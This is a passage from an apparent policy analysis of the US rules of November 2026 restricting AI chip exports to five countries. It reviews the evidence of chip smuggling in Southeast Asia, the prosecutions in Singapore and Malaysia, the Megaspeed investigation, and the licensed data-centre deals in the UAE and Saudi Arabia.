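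BIS did not publish evidence for each country, as the small news site Bureaucracy Times pointed out in *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). The BIS press release does not name the five countries. Readers have to infer why each one was included from court cases, news reports and company announcements.

By July 2025 Washington had begun preparing licence requirements for Malaysia, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. SemiMedia reported that this earlier draft also covered Thailand, with exemptions to protect the chip-packaging industry there. So Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil joined the list at some point in the following 16 months. Singapore and Malaysia have long records that need separate treatment.

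#### Thailand

The public case against Thailand is fairly strong. Two of the American prosecutions described earlier involve alleged shipments to or through the country, and Tom's Hardware identified the unnamed buyer in the much larger Super Micro case as Thai. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* also cites press reports from May that linked alleged diversion to a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's efforts to build national AI capacity. If that is right, the Thai government would have a conflict of interest in investigating a company it wanted to succeed.

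The Lowy Institute's *Thailand's semiconductor plan has a Washington problem* calls Southeast Asia, including Thailand, a consistent source of leakage, and blames this on institutions too weak to enforce controls as complicated as the American ones. It credits Malaysia with serious efforts to improve.

Chinese companies are also building in Thailand. In January 2025 the country's investment board approved a data-hosting project worth about $3.8 billion by TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Two months later it approved a 300-megawatt data centre by the Chinese operator Beijing Haoyang. Such projects could be a source of demand for restricted chips, and a 300-megawatt site could power more than 200,000 H100s. But neither approval shows that anyone has broken American law, and a Chinese-owned data centre can run on Chinese chips or ordinary processors.

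#### Indonesia

The best-documented Indonesian case involves no smuggling at all. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* traced a sale of 32 Nvidia GB200 racks, worth about $100 million, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server maker partly owned by China's Inspur. Indosat already had a customer for the racks, a Shanghai company called INF Tech, which would use them remotely from a data centre in Jakarta. Applying the figure for one rack given earlier:

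32 × 2,592,000 = 82,944,000 TPP

That is almost seven times the threshold in section 744.24. The companies apparently thought the arrangement was lawful, and it was, as the rules were usually understood in 2025.

This case is a weaker reason for listing Indonesia than it seems. Since November 2026, the same rental has needed a licence under section 744.24, whether in Jakarta, Lisbon or Nairobi. The listing adds an earlier review, because Indosat's supplier would have to apply before shipping anything and BIS could ask about customers before deciding whether to allow the shipment. That review is useful, but its value isn't specific to Indonesia and would be the same in Lisbon.

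There is much less public evidence of chips leaving Indonesia for China. The country does not appear in any of the five American cases or on the routes C4ADS identified. Officials may have intelligence that they cannot publish. They may also have reasoned that smugglers would move to Indonesia if neighboring Singapore and Malaysia tightened controls. That would be sensible planning, but it would rest on a prediction rather than evidence that smugglers already use Indonesia.

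#### Brazil

The case for including Brazil is the weakest. Brazil is not on any of the documented smuggling routes and is on the other side of the world from the other four countries. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule never explains why Brazil is included, and suggests that the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. TikTok announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) in a data centre there with Brazilian partners. The first phase is planned to have about 200 megawatts, enough for about 150,000 H100s, or three times Brazil's ceiling under the Diffusion Rule.

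Pecém fits the timing and the scale, and nobody has offered a better explanation. But section 744.23 already required a licence to send H100s to a ByteDance data centre, so Washington did not need to list Brazil to keep them out. The listing would matter if a Brazilian partner bought the chips and TikTok used no more than half the computing power, or if the partner hid how much TikTok was using.

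TikTok uses computing power mainly to choose videos, which the exemption for recommender systems is meant to cover, but that exemption applies only to section 744.24. A Brazilian company that bought chips to run TikTok's feed would still need a licence because it is in Brazil, while a Chilean one might need only to have a report filed with BIS. If officials were worried that TikTok would also use its Brazilian servers to train ByteDance's language models, listing Brazil let them examine the project despite the exemption. This is guesswork, which BIS could have prevented by explaining its reasons in the preamble.

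### Hosts that BIS did not name

India's omission is the hardest to explain on the evidence. India was also on the C4ADS smuggling routes. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 Dell servers with advanced AI chips to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. At eight chips per server, that is nearly 8,900 chips sent to a country under a U.S. arms embargo. No comparable case has come to light in Brazil or Indonesia.

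Japan shows that Chinese companies rent chips in allied countries as well. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, had gained access to much of a data centre in Osaka with about 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Each has a TPP of about 36,000, so Tencent would need only 334 of them to cross the threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3

The Osaka rental now needs a licence under section 744.24 even though Japan is not on the list. The best argument for leaving Japan off is probably that the new control covers rentals everywhere, so the list only has to cover places where the chips themselves might be diverted, and nobody has produced much evidence of diversion from Japan. That argument does not work for India, where the reported problem was chips leaving the country.

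Membership in Group A:5, the EAR's column for close partners, is another possible explanation. Japan and India are in it, and none of the five is. BIS already exempts A:5 countries from the D-group licence requirements, so officials may have been unwilling to treat a member as a diversion risk. Singapore was singled out despite being in A:6, a group for less close partners. Many countries outside A:5 were not singled out, including Chile and the Philippines, though neither hosts many AI chips so far.

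Trade talks, military ties and reluctance to start another quarrel with New Delhi could also have contributed. BIS does not appear to have explained why it left any country off.

### Who chose the countries

The choice is harder to interpret because of who wrote the rule. Export control rules normally start at BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments review them before publication. In its announcement, BIS describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule's preamble also names them as the drafters.

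Agencies do not usually tell the public that someone else wrote their rules. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. BIS may have wanted companies and foreign governments that disliked the rule to know who was responsible for it.

The basis for the list is less certain. BIS's enforcement officers carry out end-use checks and know which foreign officials cooperate, but the announcement doesn't indicate that they chose the five. The Treasury has other information, including banks' reports of suspicious payments, and payments from China were an important part of the Gatekeeper case. The National Security Council can draw on the intelligence agencies. The list could therefore rest on very good unpublished evidence. It could also reflect bargaining over trade, since the Treasury has led negotiations with China and takes part in many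 others. Brazil had been in a bitter tariff dispute with Washington since July 2025, and some Brazilians will suspect a connection, but there is no public evidence of one.

BIS now has to apply a list that others wrote. Its licensing officers must judge each country's export controls and coordination with BIS without a published account of what was wrong with them. If Thailand passes a new law next year, the officers can respond by granting licences faster, but they may have no say in whether Thailand comes off the list. The Treasury has no formal role in future additions, so these may be made for different reasons than the first five.

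### Reactions in Brasília, Bangkok and Jakarta

Brazil's government was cautious. Vargas's *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) found no official statement on 17 November, the day after the rule appeared for public inspection. Later that day, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government was assessing the rule's effects.

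Brazilian commentators were blunter. Juliana Antonelli, director of the Brazilian institute Atlantos, took the national security argument seriously and stressed that the rule is not a ban. But in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, Antonelli (2026) also called the listing a message of distrust that turns ordinary trade into a permanent process of political authorisation. She pointed out that China has been Brazil's largest trading partner since 2009, so Brazil can't treat the U.S.-China rivalry as someone else's concern.

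The Thai and Indonesian governments do not seem to have responded publicly in the first weeks, though they could be negotiating privately. Thai and Malaysian officials had also declined to comment on the 2025 draft, according to SemiMedia. Thailand and Indonesia had reason to expect better treatment, because each had promised in a 2025 joint statement on trade to work with the United States on export controls. Washington still listed Indonesia sixteen months after its statement, without specifying in the rule what Indonesia had failed to do.

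## Singapore and Malaysia

When the United States listed Singapore and Malaysia in November 2026, Singapore had been prosecuting people over AI servers for nearly 21 months, and Malaysia had required permits to send AI chips abroad for 16 months. In public cases, a company in Singapore often orders the servers and ships them to Malaysia, where they are installed in a data centre or sent on to another country. The company's accounts and supplier correspondence are in Singapore, but investigators have to go to Malaysia to count the servers.

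### A billing centre and a host

Singapore's role in the chip trade is mostly administrative. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singaporean subsidiary in 2025, up 72 per cent in a year, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, but few of the chips enter the country, and the total includes some sales in Taiwan and China. Nvidia's annual accounts for fiscal 2026 instead classify revenue by where the customer is headquartered, as The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* notes, so Singapore no longer stands out in them.

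Malaysia has most of Southeast Asia's working AI capacity, in the view of the Malaysian bank CIMB, which The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* quotes. Industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. If that half ran nothing but H100s, it would hold:

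700,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.3 kilowatts per chip ≈ 540,000 H100s

The real number must be much lower, because ordinary servers and cooling use a lot of the power. The estimate of a half also cannot be checked at present. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China. Operators had never had to disclose them, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in November 2026 that Western companies dominate the largest data centres and mostly use them for their own work. He and the industry sources could both be right if Chinese customers rent mainly from other operators.

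Nvidia has a limit of its own. It requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, The Straits Times reports. That is just below the 50 per cent at which BIS considers a Chinese company the primary user of a data centre, so a partner that keeps to the limit at each site should avoid the older control. It could still break the new one. If a single Chinese customer took the whole 49 per cent, the partner would cross the threshold in section 744.24 with:

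12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1,550 H100s

### How Singapore prosecutes without enforcing American law

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to get around them. Section 424B of its Penal Code punishes fraud by false representation with up to 20 years in prison. The home affairs minister described the offence as making false statements to get someone to do something they otherwise would not have done (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025).

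Server makers ask buyers to certify who will use the machines, partly because American law penalises sellers who ignore signs of diversion. A buyer who signs a false certificate deceives the server maker, and Singaporean police can investigate that deception without deciding whether anyone violated the EAR.

The main case began with an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025 police raided 22 locations, and the next day prosecutors charged three men over transactions worth $390 million, according to The Business Times' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, woman tied to affair with Nvidia's Jensen Huang*. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia Group, a technology business, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of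 servers that were meant for someone else. It also alleges that a separate defendant, Li Ming, told Super Micro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out.

Prosecutors charged a third Aperia executive in April 2026 and four companies that July, and also added money-laundering charges. Police blocked the sale of a S$55 million (about $43 million) house that Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, allegedly bought partly with the proceeds. Li is charged with helping another company's director neglect his duties, which could worry people who lend their names to shell companies for a fee. Wei denies all the charges, which his lawyers call "misconceived", according to CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase*. The Aperia companies also deny wrongdoing.

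In November 2026 prosecutors moved on to Aperia's customers. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports 41 charges against Shi Bingjie, an executive at two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million. Prosecutors allege that the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were proceeds of Aperia's fraud, so they do not need to show that Shi lied to a server maker. The companies could face fines of twice the proceeds. If a court accepts this argument, Singapore can punish buyers further down the chain who never had contact with Dell or Super Micro.

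The servers' price suggests some caution about what was in them:

$100,000,000 ÷ 917 ≈ $109,000 per server

That is less than half the price of the H100 servers in the Earthmade case. The total was somewhat above $100 million, but many of the machines probably had weaker or fewer chips. The authorities do not claim that every server contained Nvidia chips.

Singapore applies the same approach to other goods. Singapore Customs' *Three Companies and Three Individuals Charged Over Alleged Scheme* (2026) describes a case in which exporters allegedly lied about the origin of mattresses worth more than S$23 million to avoid U.S. import duties. Cases like this make it easier for Singapore to tell Beijing that its chip prosecutions are ordinary fraud cases.

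The approach is slow, though. Shi's next hearing is on 4 January 2027, almost two years after the first arrests, and the original defendants were still awaiting pre-trial conferences in August 2026. The approach also depends on finding a false statement, and a data centre that rented H100s to a Chinese company in 2025 may not have made one.

### What Malaysia's permit covers

Malaysia requires permission before AI chips leave the country. Washington was pressing for closer supervision by March 2025. In *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*, Gao and Hawkins quote Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then trade minister, as saying that the Americans wanted servers to reach the right data centres and "not suddenly move to another ship".

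Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 lets the trade ministry control movements of goods with possible military uses. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit under the Act to export or re-export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or to ship them through the country. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* explains that importing the chips needs no permit. Giving customs false information about the chips is a separate offence under the Customs Act 1967.

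Malaysian officials decide who gets the permit, and Malaysia, like Singapore, says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. The permit also has no effect on a Chinese company that uses chips remotely while they stay in Johor. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* therefore goes too far in concluding that the permit "effectively makes Malaysia an extension of US export controls".

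#### The claim that Malaysia cannot stop re-exports

At the end of November 2026, The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reported that the Malaysian government "admits it lacks specific laws to stop physical chip re-exports". The article quoted no official saying this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with a permit requirement that customs officers had been enforcing for months.

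The confusion may come from a remark about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting chips. On 12 November, the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he could not see which law he would use to investigate Speedmatrix if it was buying chips "for their own use in the data centres", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He was talking about use inside Malaysia. His ministry confirmed the next day that chips leaving the country need a permit.

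Malaysia can therefore stop a re-export today, but it may not be able to punish one that took place before its new permit requirement began in July 2025. The servers that Aperia allegedly bought under false pretences date from before March 2025. If they passed through Malaysia before the requirement began, Malaysian prosecutors would probably have to find a false customs declaration to bring a case.

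Malaysia also has trouble knowing which shipments to look for. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari asked Washington for a list of buyers on 1 December, telling Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." This is surprising from a trade minister, because customs should have a declaration for every server that arrived lawfully, though tariff codes do not single out AI servers. The planned duty on data centres to declare their chips would help, but the ministry could compare arrivals with departures much sooner if Nvidia or BIS gave it the buyers' names.

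### The airport seizures

Malaysian customs made its best-known finds at Kuala Lumpur International Airport, where officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30, worth about RM49.5 million ($12.2 million), on 15 October. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that the October servers had been declared as electronic components. They were in transit between two Asian countries that customs did not name, and a Malaysian firm had helped arrange the shipment.

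The average values of the servers differ a lot:

June: $13,000,000 ÷ 72 ≈ $181,000 each

October: $12,200,000 ÷ 30 ≈ $407,000 each

The October servers probably had newer chips, although officials have not identified the models.

Customs believes one syndicate was behind both shipments and at least three others, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October seizures alone were worth about RM103 million at October's exchange rate, so the other cases were probably small. If each of the 102 servers held eight chips, the two seizures stopped 816 chips, roughly 0.1 per cent of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025.

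The seizures show how smugglers use a transit country. Associated Press (2026) reported that, according to customs, the syndicate routed servers through Malaysia so the equipment would face no restrictions on the way to its next destination. Officers made both seizures in the airport's free trade zone. These cases give inspectors a better reason to look in such zones than the American indictments did, since the indictments offered little evidence about them.

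The United States listed Malaysia about three weeks after Malaysian customs announced the October seizure. No one has suggested that the seizure caused the listing, but Malaysian customs officials could reasonably question what credit their country received for it.

### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre had installed a GB300 rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which together have about as much total processing performance (TPP) as 246 H100s. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that made the rack, said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte did not name the customer and did not know how the rack had reached China.

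Bloomberg found the serial numbers in Chinese financial documents. A Shanghai company had pledged the rack as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, according to *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026), from the small news site Newsbricks. A borrower who offers smuggled servers as security has to describe them to the lender, and investigators can then ask the manufacturer who bought them.

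Chinese central bank records may provide more evidence of this kind. Reuters reported that they list up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, used to raise money. Much of it was at the same data centre. The records don't establish that all this equipment contained restricted chips, but with the serial numbers, manufacturers could trace it in the same way.

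A serial number shows who first bought a rack, but not the route it took. The customer may have imported the rack into Malaysia and re-exported it, which would have required a permit by then, or may have redirected it before it arrived. Malaysian customs records might show which happened. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed diverted the rack. Gigabyte reportedly said that its customer is not among the firms Washington has since blacklisted.

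Gigabyte says it had the necessary export permits and the customer's written promise not to resell the rack to a restricted destination. It made further, smaller shipments to the same customer after late 2025, and apparently did not know anything was wrong until journalists published the serial numbers. BIS relies heavily on suppliers to vet their customers, and in this case the customer's written promise offered little protection.

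### Megaspeed as a test of cooperation

Megaspeed's assets rose from $32.9 million to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*, and the *New York Times* reported that it bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces Megaspeed's origins to 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud-computing company. Megaspeed allegedly sent chips to China or gave Chinese companies unlawful access to them elsewhere. It denies wrongdoing, and American authorities had disclosed no charges against it by mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

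The table combines two official accounts from that month, one from Singapore's home affairs ministry (The Straits Times, *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, 2026) and one from the U.S. Commerce and Justice Departments (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026).

| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
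| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an investigation | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs start their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed | |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS carries out an end-use check at Megaspeed | Police take part, interview Alice Huang and impound her passport |
| July 2025 onwards | Provides "limited information or assistance", according to Singapore | Asks for help in getting records from Super Micro |
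| February 2026 | | Police find insufficient evidence against Huang over the server declarations, warn her for misleading them about her role, and return her passport |
| November 2026 | Adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | Says that it is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people |

Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on the day of the June check. If so, the two governments had been investigating the same company separately for about four months. The Commerce Department already had its Megaspeed investigation open in March 2025, when Shanmugam said publicly that Singapore was asking Washington for information about servers going to Malaysia.

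American officials were allowed in to conduct the check, Singaporean police interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive the same day, and she could not leave the country. Officials in Singapore could examine Megaspeed's records and question its staff, but they could not count most of the servers because the companies under investigation had sent them on to Malaysia.

Singapore's police then needed the supplier's files, as well as evidence from the destination, to find out whether servers that companies had declared for Malaysia had gone somewhere else. The ministry says that Super Micro gave "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did little to help. The American statement, as Reuters reported it, did not address this complaint.

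American prosecutors may have had good reasons for holding back. They were preparing their own case over Super Micro servers, in which they charged three people in March 2026, and may have worried about leaks or about evidence reaching a foreign police force early. However, Singapore dropped the false-declaration case against Huang in February 2026, and she left the same day. Singapore has not claimed that Super Micro's records would have changed the outcome. But when American officials next ask for quick help, Singapore's police can point out how little help they received in this case.

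#### Malaysia and the missing request

Johari said on 10 November 2026 that Malaysia was not investigating Speedmatrix, because it had no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. But Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information about where the servers went.

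Both accounts could be true if the Singaporean police asked informally, or if they asked about Aperia's servers rather than Megaspeed's. Neither government has explained the discrepancy. If Malaysia will not act without a formal request, Singapore or Washington could send one.

Malaysia's position changed quickly once the case was in the news. On 13 November the trade ministry denied that it had ever cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. It described its visits to their data centres as routine, and said it was checking with customs whether any of their chips had left the country. Johari still wanted documents before accusing anyone, and told journalists "We cannot simply accuse," according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. That is a reasonable standard for a prosecution, but he wanted shipping manifests and customs declarations,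 which his own government should already have.

#### Nvidia's role

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but shipping records that Reuters reviewed show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. Some of that hardware seems to have arrived after Nvidia's decision, perhaps from server makers that already had the chips in stock, though some of the imports may not have been restricted. The Entity List is a stronger barrier because every supplier of goods subject to the EAR has to obey it.

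The case also led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign on 12 November after reports about his connection with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Some American officials suspect that she had ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects this, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit* reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November while it continued to investigate whether a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. The episode matters for enforcement because BIS depends on Nvidia to screen customers and hand over sales records. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that Nvidia has set up a board committee on national security and export controls and is recruiting a chief compliance officer.

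Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to make an inventory of its chips. Investigators will still need to check it against manufacturers' records.

### Answers to the November rule

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that his government could facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He expected to manage any loss of transhipment business but was more concerned about local companies that need the chips. The same day, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, met Jeffrey Kessler of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

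Wong also said that the government tracks how data centres in Singapore use these chips and knows "exactly how they are deployed". If so, Singapore already has much of the information that BIS lacks for most other countries. Regular access to those records would be more useful to BIS than occasional visits, and would be worth requesting in return for faster licences.

Malaysia told its companies to follow the American rules. Johari said any operator that wanted American chips would have to do so, and promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had clarified the requirements. The ministry pledged to tell operators not to host or serve the firms Washington had blacklisted, although it says only two of the three supposedly Malaysian firms are Malaysian. On 30 November, Deputy Minister Sim Tze Tzin told Parliament that the government had directed operators using chips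 of "five nanometres and below" to follow the BIS rules, according to The Rakyat Post.

That measure is a poor match for the American one. Five nanometres describes a generation of manufacturing technology, while BIS counts computing power. Nvidia's older A100 uses a 7-nanometre process, but its TPP is above the 4,800 threshold:

312 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 4,992 TPP

The direction, as Sim described it, would not cover the 400 A100s in the Florida smuggling case but would cover chips in recent phones. Neither minister named a Malaysian penalty for an operator that ignores BIS, so for now the main risk to an operator is losing access to American chips.

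Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026 (RM123.5 billion of RM350.4 billion). Bankers told The Straits Times that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled. In CIMB's worst case, six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of ongoing construction would cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The country as a whole could absorb that loss, but the companies building data centres might not survive the disruption.

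#### The pause in shipments

In late November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Super Micro and other manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Nvidia declined to comment, and the newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. Indian Defence News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) describes the halt as temporary and reports a mechanism for releasing delayed orders, but it relies on an anonymous source and gives no date.

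The reported halt may go further than the rule, which exempts shipments to American-owned companies from the licence requirement. Nvidia may be waiting to learn how to apply for the licences that its other customers need. One cloud executive told the *Financial Times*, "No one knows how to apply for this licence." Meanwhile, bankers stopped about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singaporean company that planned to rent computing power to ByteDance.

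Nvidia could do all this within about a week of the rule taking effect, whereas Malaysia does not expect its data-centre bill to reach Parliament until 2027. But the pause affects only new servers, so Chinese customers can keep using the capacity they already rent in Malaysia until the February licence deadline, and possibly afterwards if operators ignore it. Washington would need to identify those operators to stop them, and the Malaysian government is still collecting that information.

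#### Article 5.2

Washington can also point to a treaty commitment, Article 5.2 of the Malaysia–U.S. Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which deals with aligning Malaysia with American export controls, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. This is consistent with Malaysia's refusal to enforce foreign controls if alignment means adopting similar rules of its own, as it did with the July 2025 permit.

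Malaysia has no similar rule for remote access. Washington could argue that Article 5.2 calls for one, and the data-centre bill would be an obvious place to put it. Malaysian politicians are already wary. In November the opposition member Wan Ahmad Fayhsal asked whether Malaysia would have to impose sanctions on China if the United States did. The trade ministry had previously said that Malaysia need only act on matters of shared concern, but that assurance was about Article 5.1, which covers import restrictions. China accounted for 17.7 per cent of Malaysia's trade in 2025, so Parliament would probably find it much harder to ban renting servers to Chinese companies than the ministry found it to require a permit for chip shipments.

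## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Unlike Malaysia, which imported most of its AI chips before Washington could attach conditions to them, the Gulf states faced U.S. conditions before they imported most of theirs. Nvidia disclosed in August 2023 that the U.S. government had told it to get licences for some sales to the Middle East. The general requirement took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Since then, any company planning a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia has first had to seek U.S. approval.

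The UAE and Saudi Arabia matter mainly because of the data centres their governments plan to build. A campus planned in Abu Dhabi is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, more than three times the capacity of all Malaysia's data centres. If its operators rented even a small part of that to Chinese companies, those companies would have much less need to smuggle chips. Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates, controls investment funds worth well over a trillion dollars and has a nuclear plant that can generate 5.6 gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund manages more than $900 billion. Smuggling through the Gulf is a lesser concern. A source told Reuters in January 2025 that smugglers were moving chips to China through the UAE, as well as Malaysia and Singapore, but no Gulf state is named in the American prosecutions described earlier.

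### Microsoft's contract with G42

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. It used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. By December 2023 it was moving away from China, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that month, "We cannot work with both sides." In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. The company said in February that it had sold its Chinese holdings.

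Two months later Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud and, according to the *New York Times*, to remove Chinese equipment. The companies negotiated security assurances with both governments but have not published them in full. Smith told Reuters that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Courts in more than 170 countries recognise such arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty, so Microsoft could pursue G42's assets without relying on Emirati judges.

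But Microsoft would have to bring the claim, and because it owns part of G42 and earns money from it, it has good reasons to settle a minor breach quietly. The U.S. government's own leverage came from the export licences, which could set conditions that a customs service has no way to enforce. Axios reported in December 2024 that the licence for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE required the company to keep out anyone who was on the Entity List or worked for an organisation headquartered in China.

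### The agreements of 2025

President Trump visited both countries in May 2025, the same week BIS announced it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus that G42 would build and American companies would help run. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others then announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus, with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

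The White House listed two main Emirati commitments. The UAE would bring its national security rules into line with American ones, including protections against diversion. It would also build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, so matching the full campus would cost:

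5 × $50–60 billion = $250–300 billion

Reuters reported that a draft of the agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Neither government has published that figure as a binding limit, and the licences issued later in 2025 covered far fewer chips.

The Saudi announcements in May were mostly commercial. The kingdom had just set up an AI company, Humain, under the Public Investment Fund. Nvidia agreed to sell Humain 18,000 GB300 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years, and the American chip designer AMD announced a joint $10 billion plan with the company. The U.S. and Saudi governments signed an AI agreement in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. According to the White House, it gives Saudi Arabia access to American systems while protecting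 the technology from foreign influence. The public description does not include a matching-investment requirement like the Emirati one, although the crown prince raised the kingdom's general investment pledge to almost $1 trillion on the same trip.

#### The licences that followed

The table gives the quantities that Microsoft and the Commerce Department disclosed. The last column converts them to H100 equivalents, using a TPP of 4,992 for an A100 and 54,000 for a GB300.

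| Licences | Recipient | Quantity disclosed | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the Biden administration | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | 119,000 |
| November 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | 119,000 |

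The conversion is rough because Microsoft did not explain how it calculated its equivalents, and "GB300" can also mean a module with two of these processors, which would double the last two figures. The list is also incomplete. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies in the UAE, after Abu Dhabi produced definite plans to invest in return.

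G42's licence alone allowed more than twice the computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have let ordinary buyers in the UAE import over three years. The Commerce Department made both G42's and Humain's licences conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but published none of the details.

### From licences to a list of approved companies

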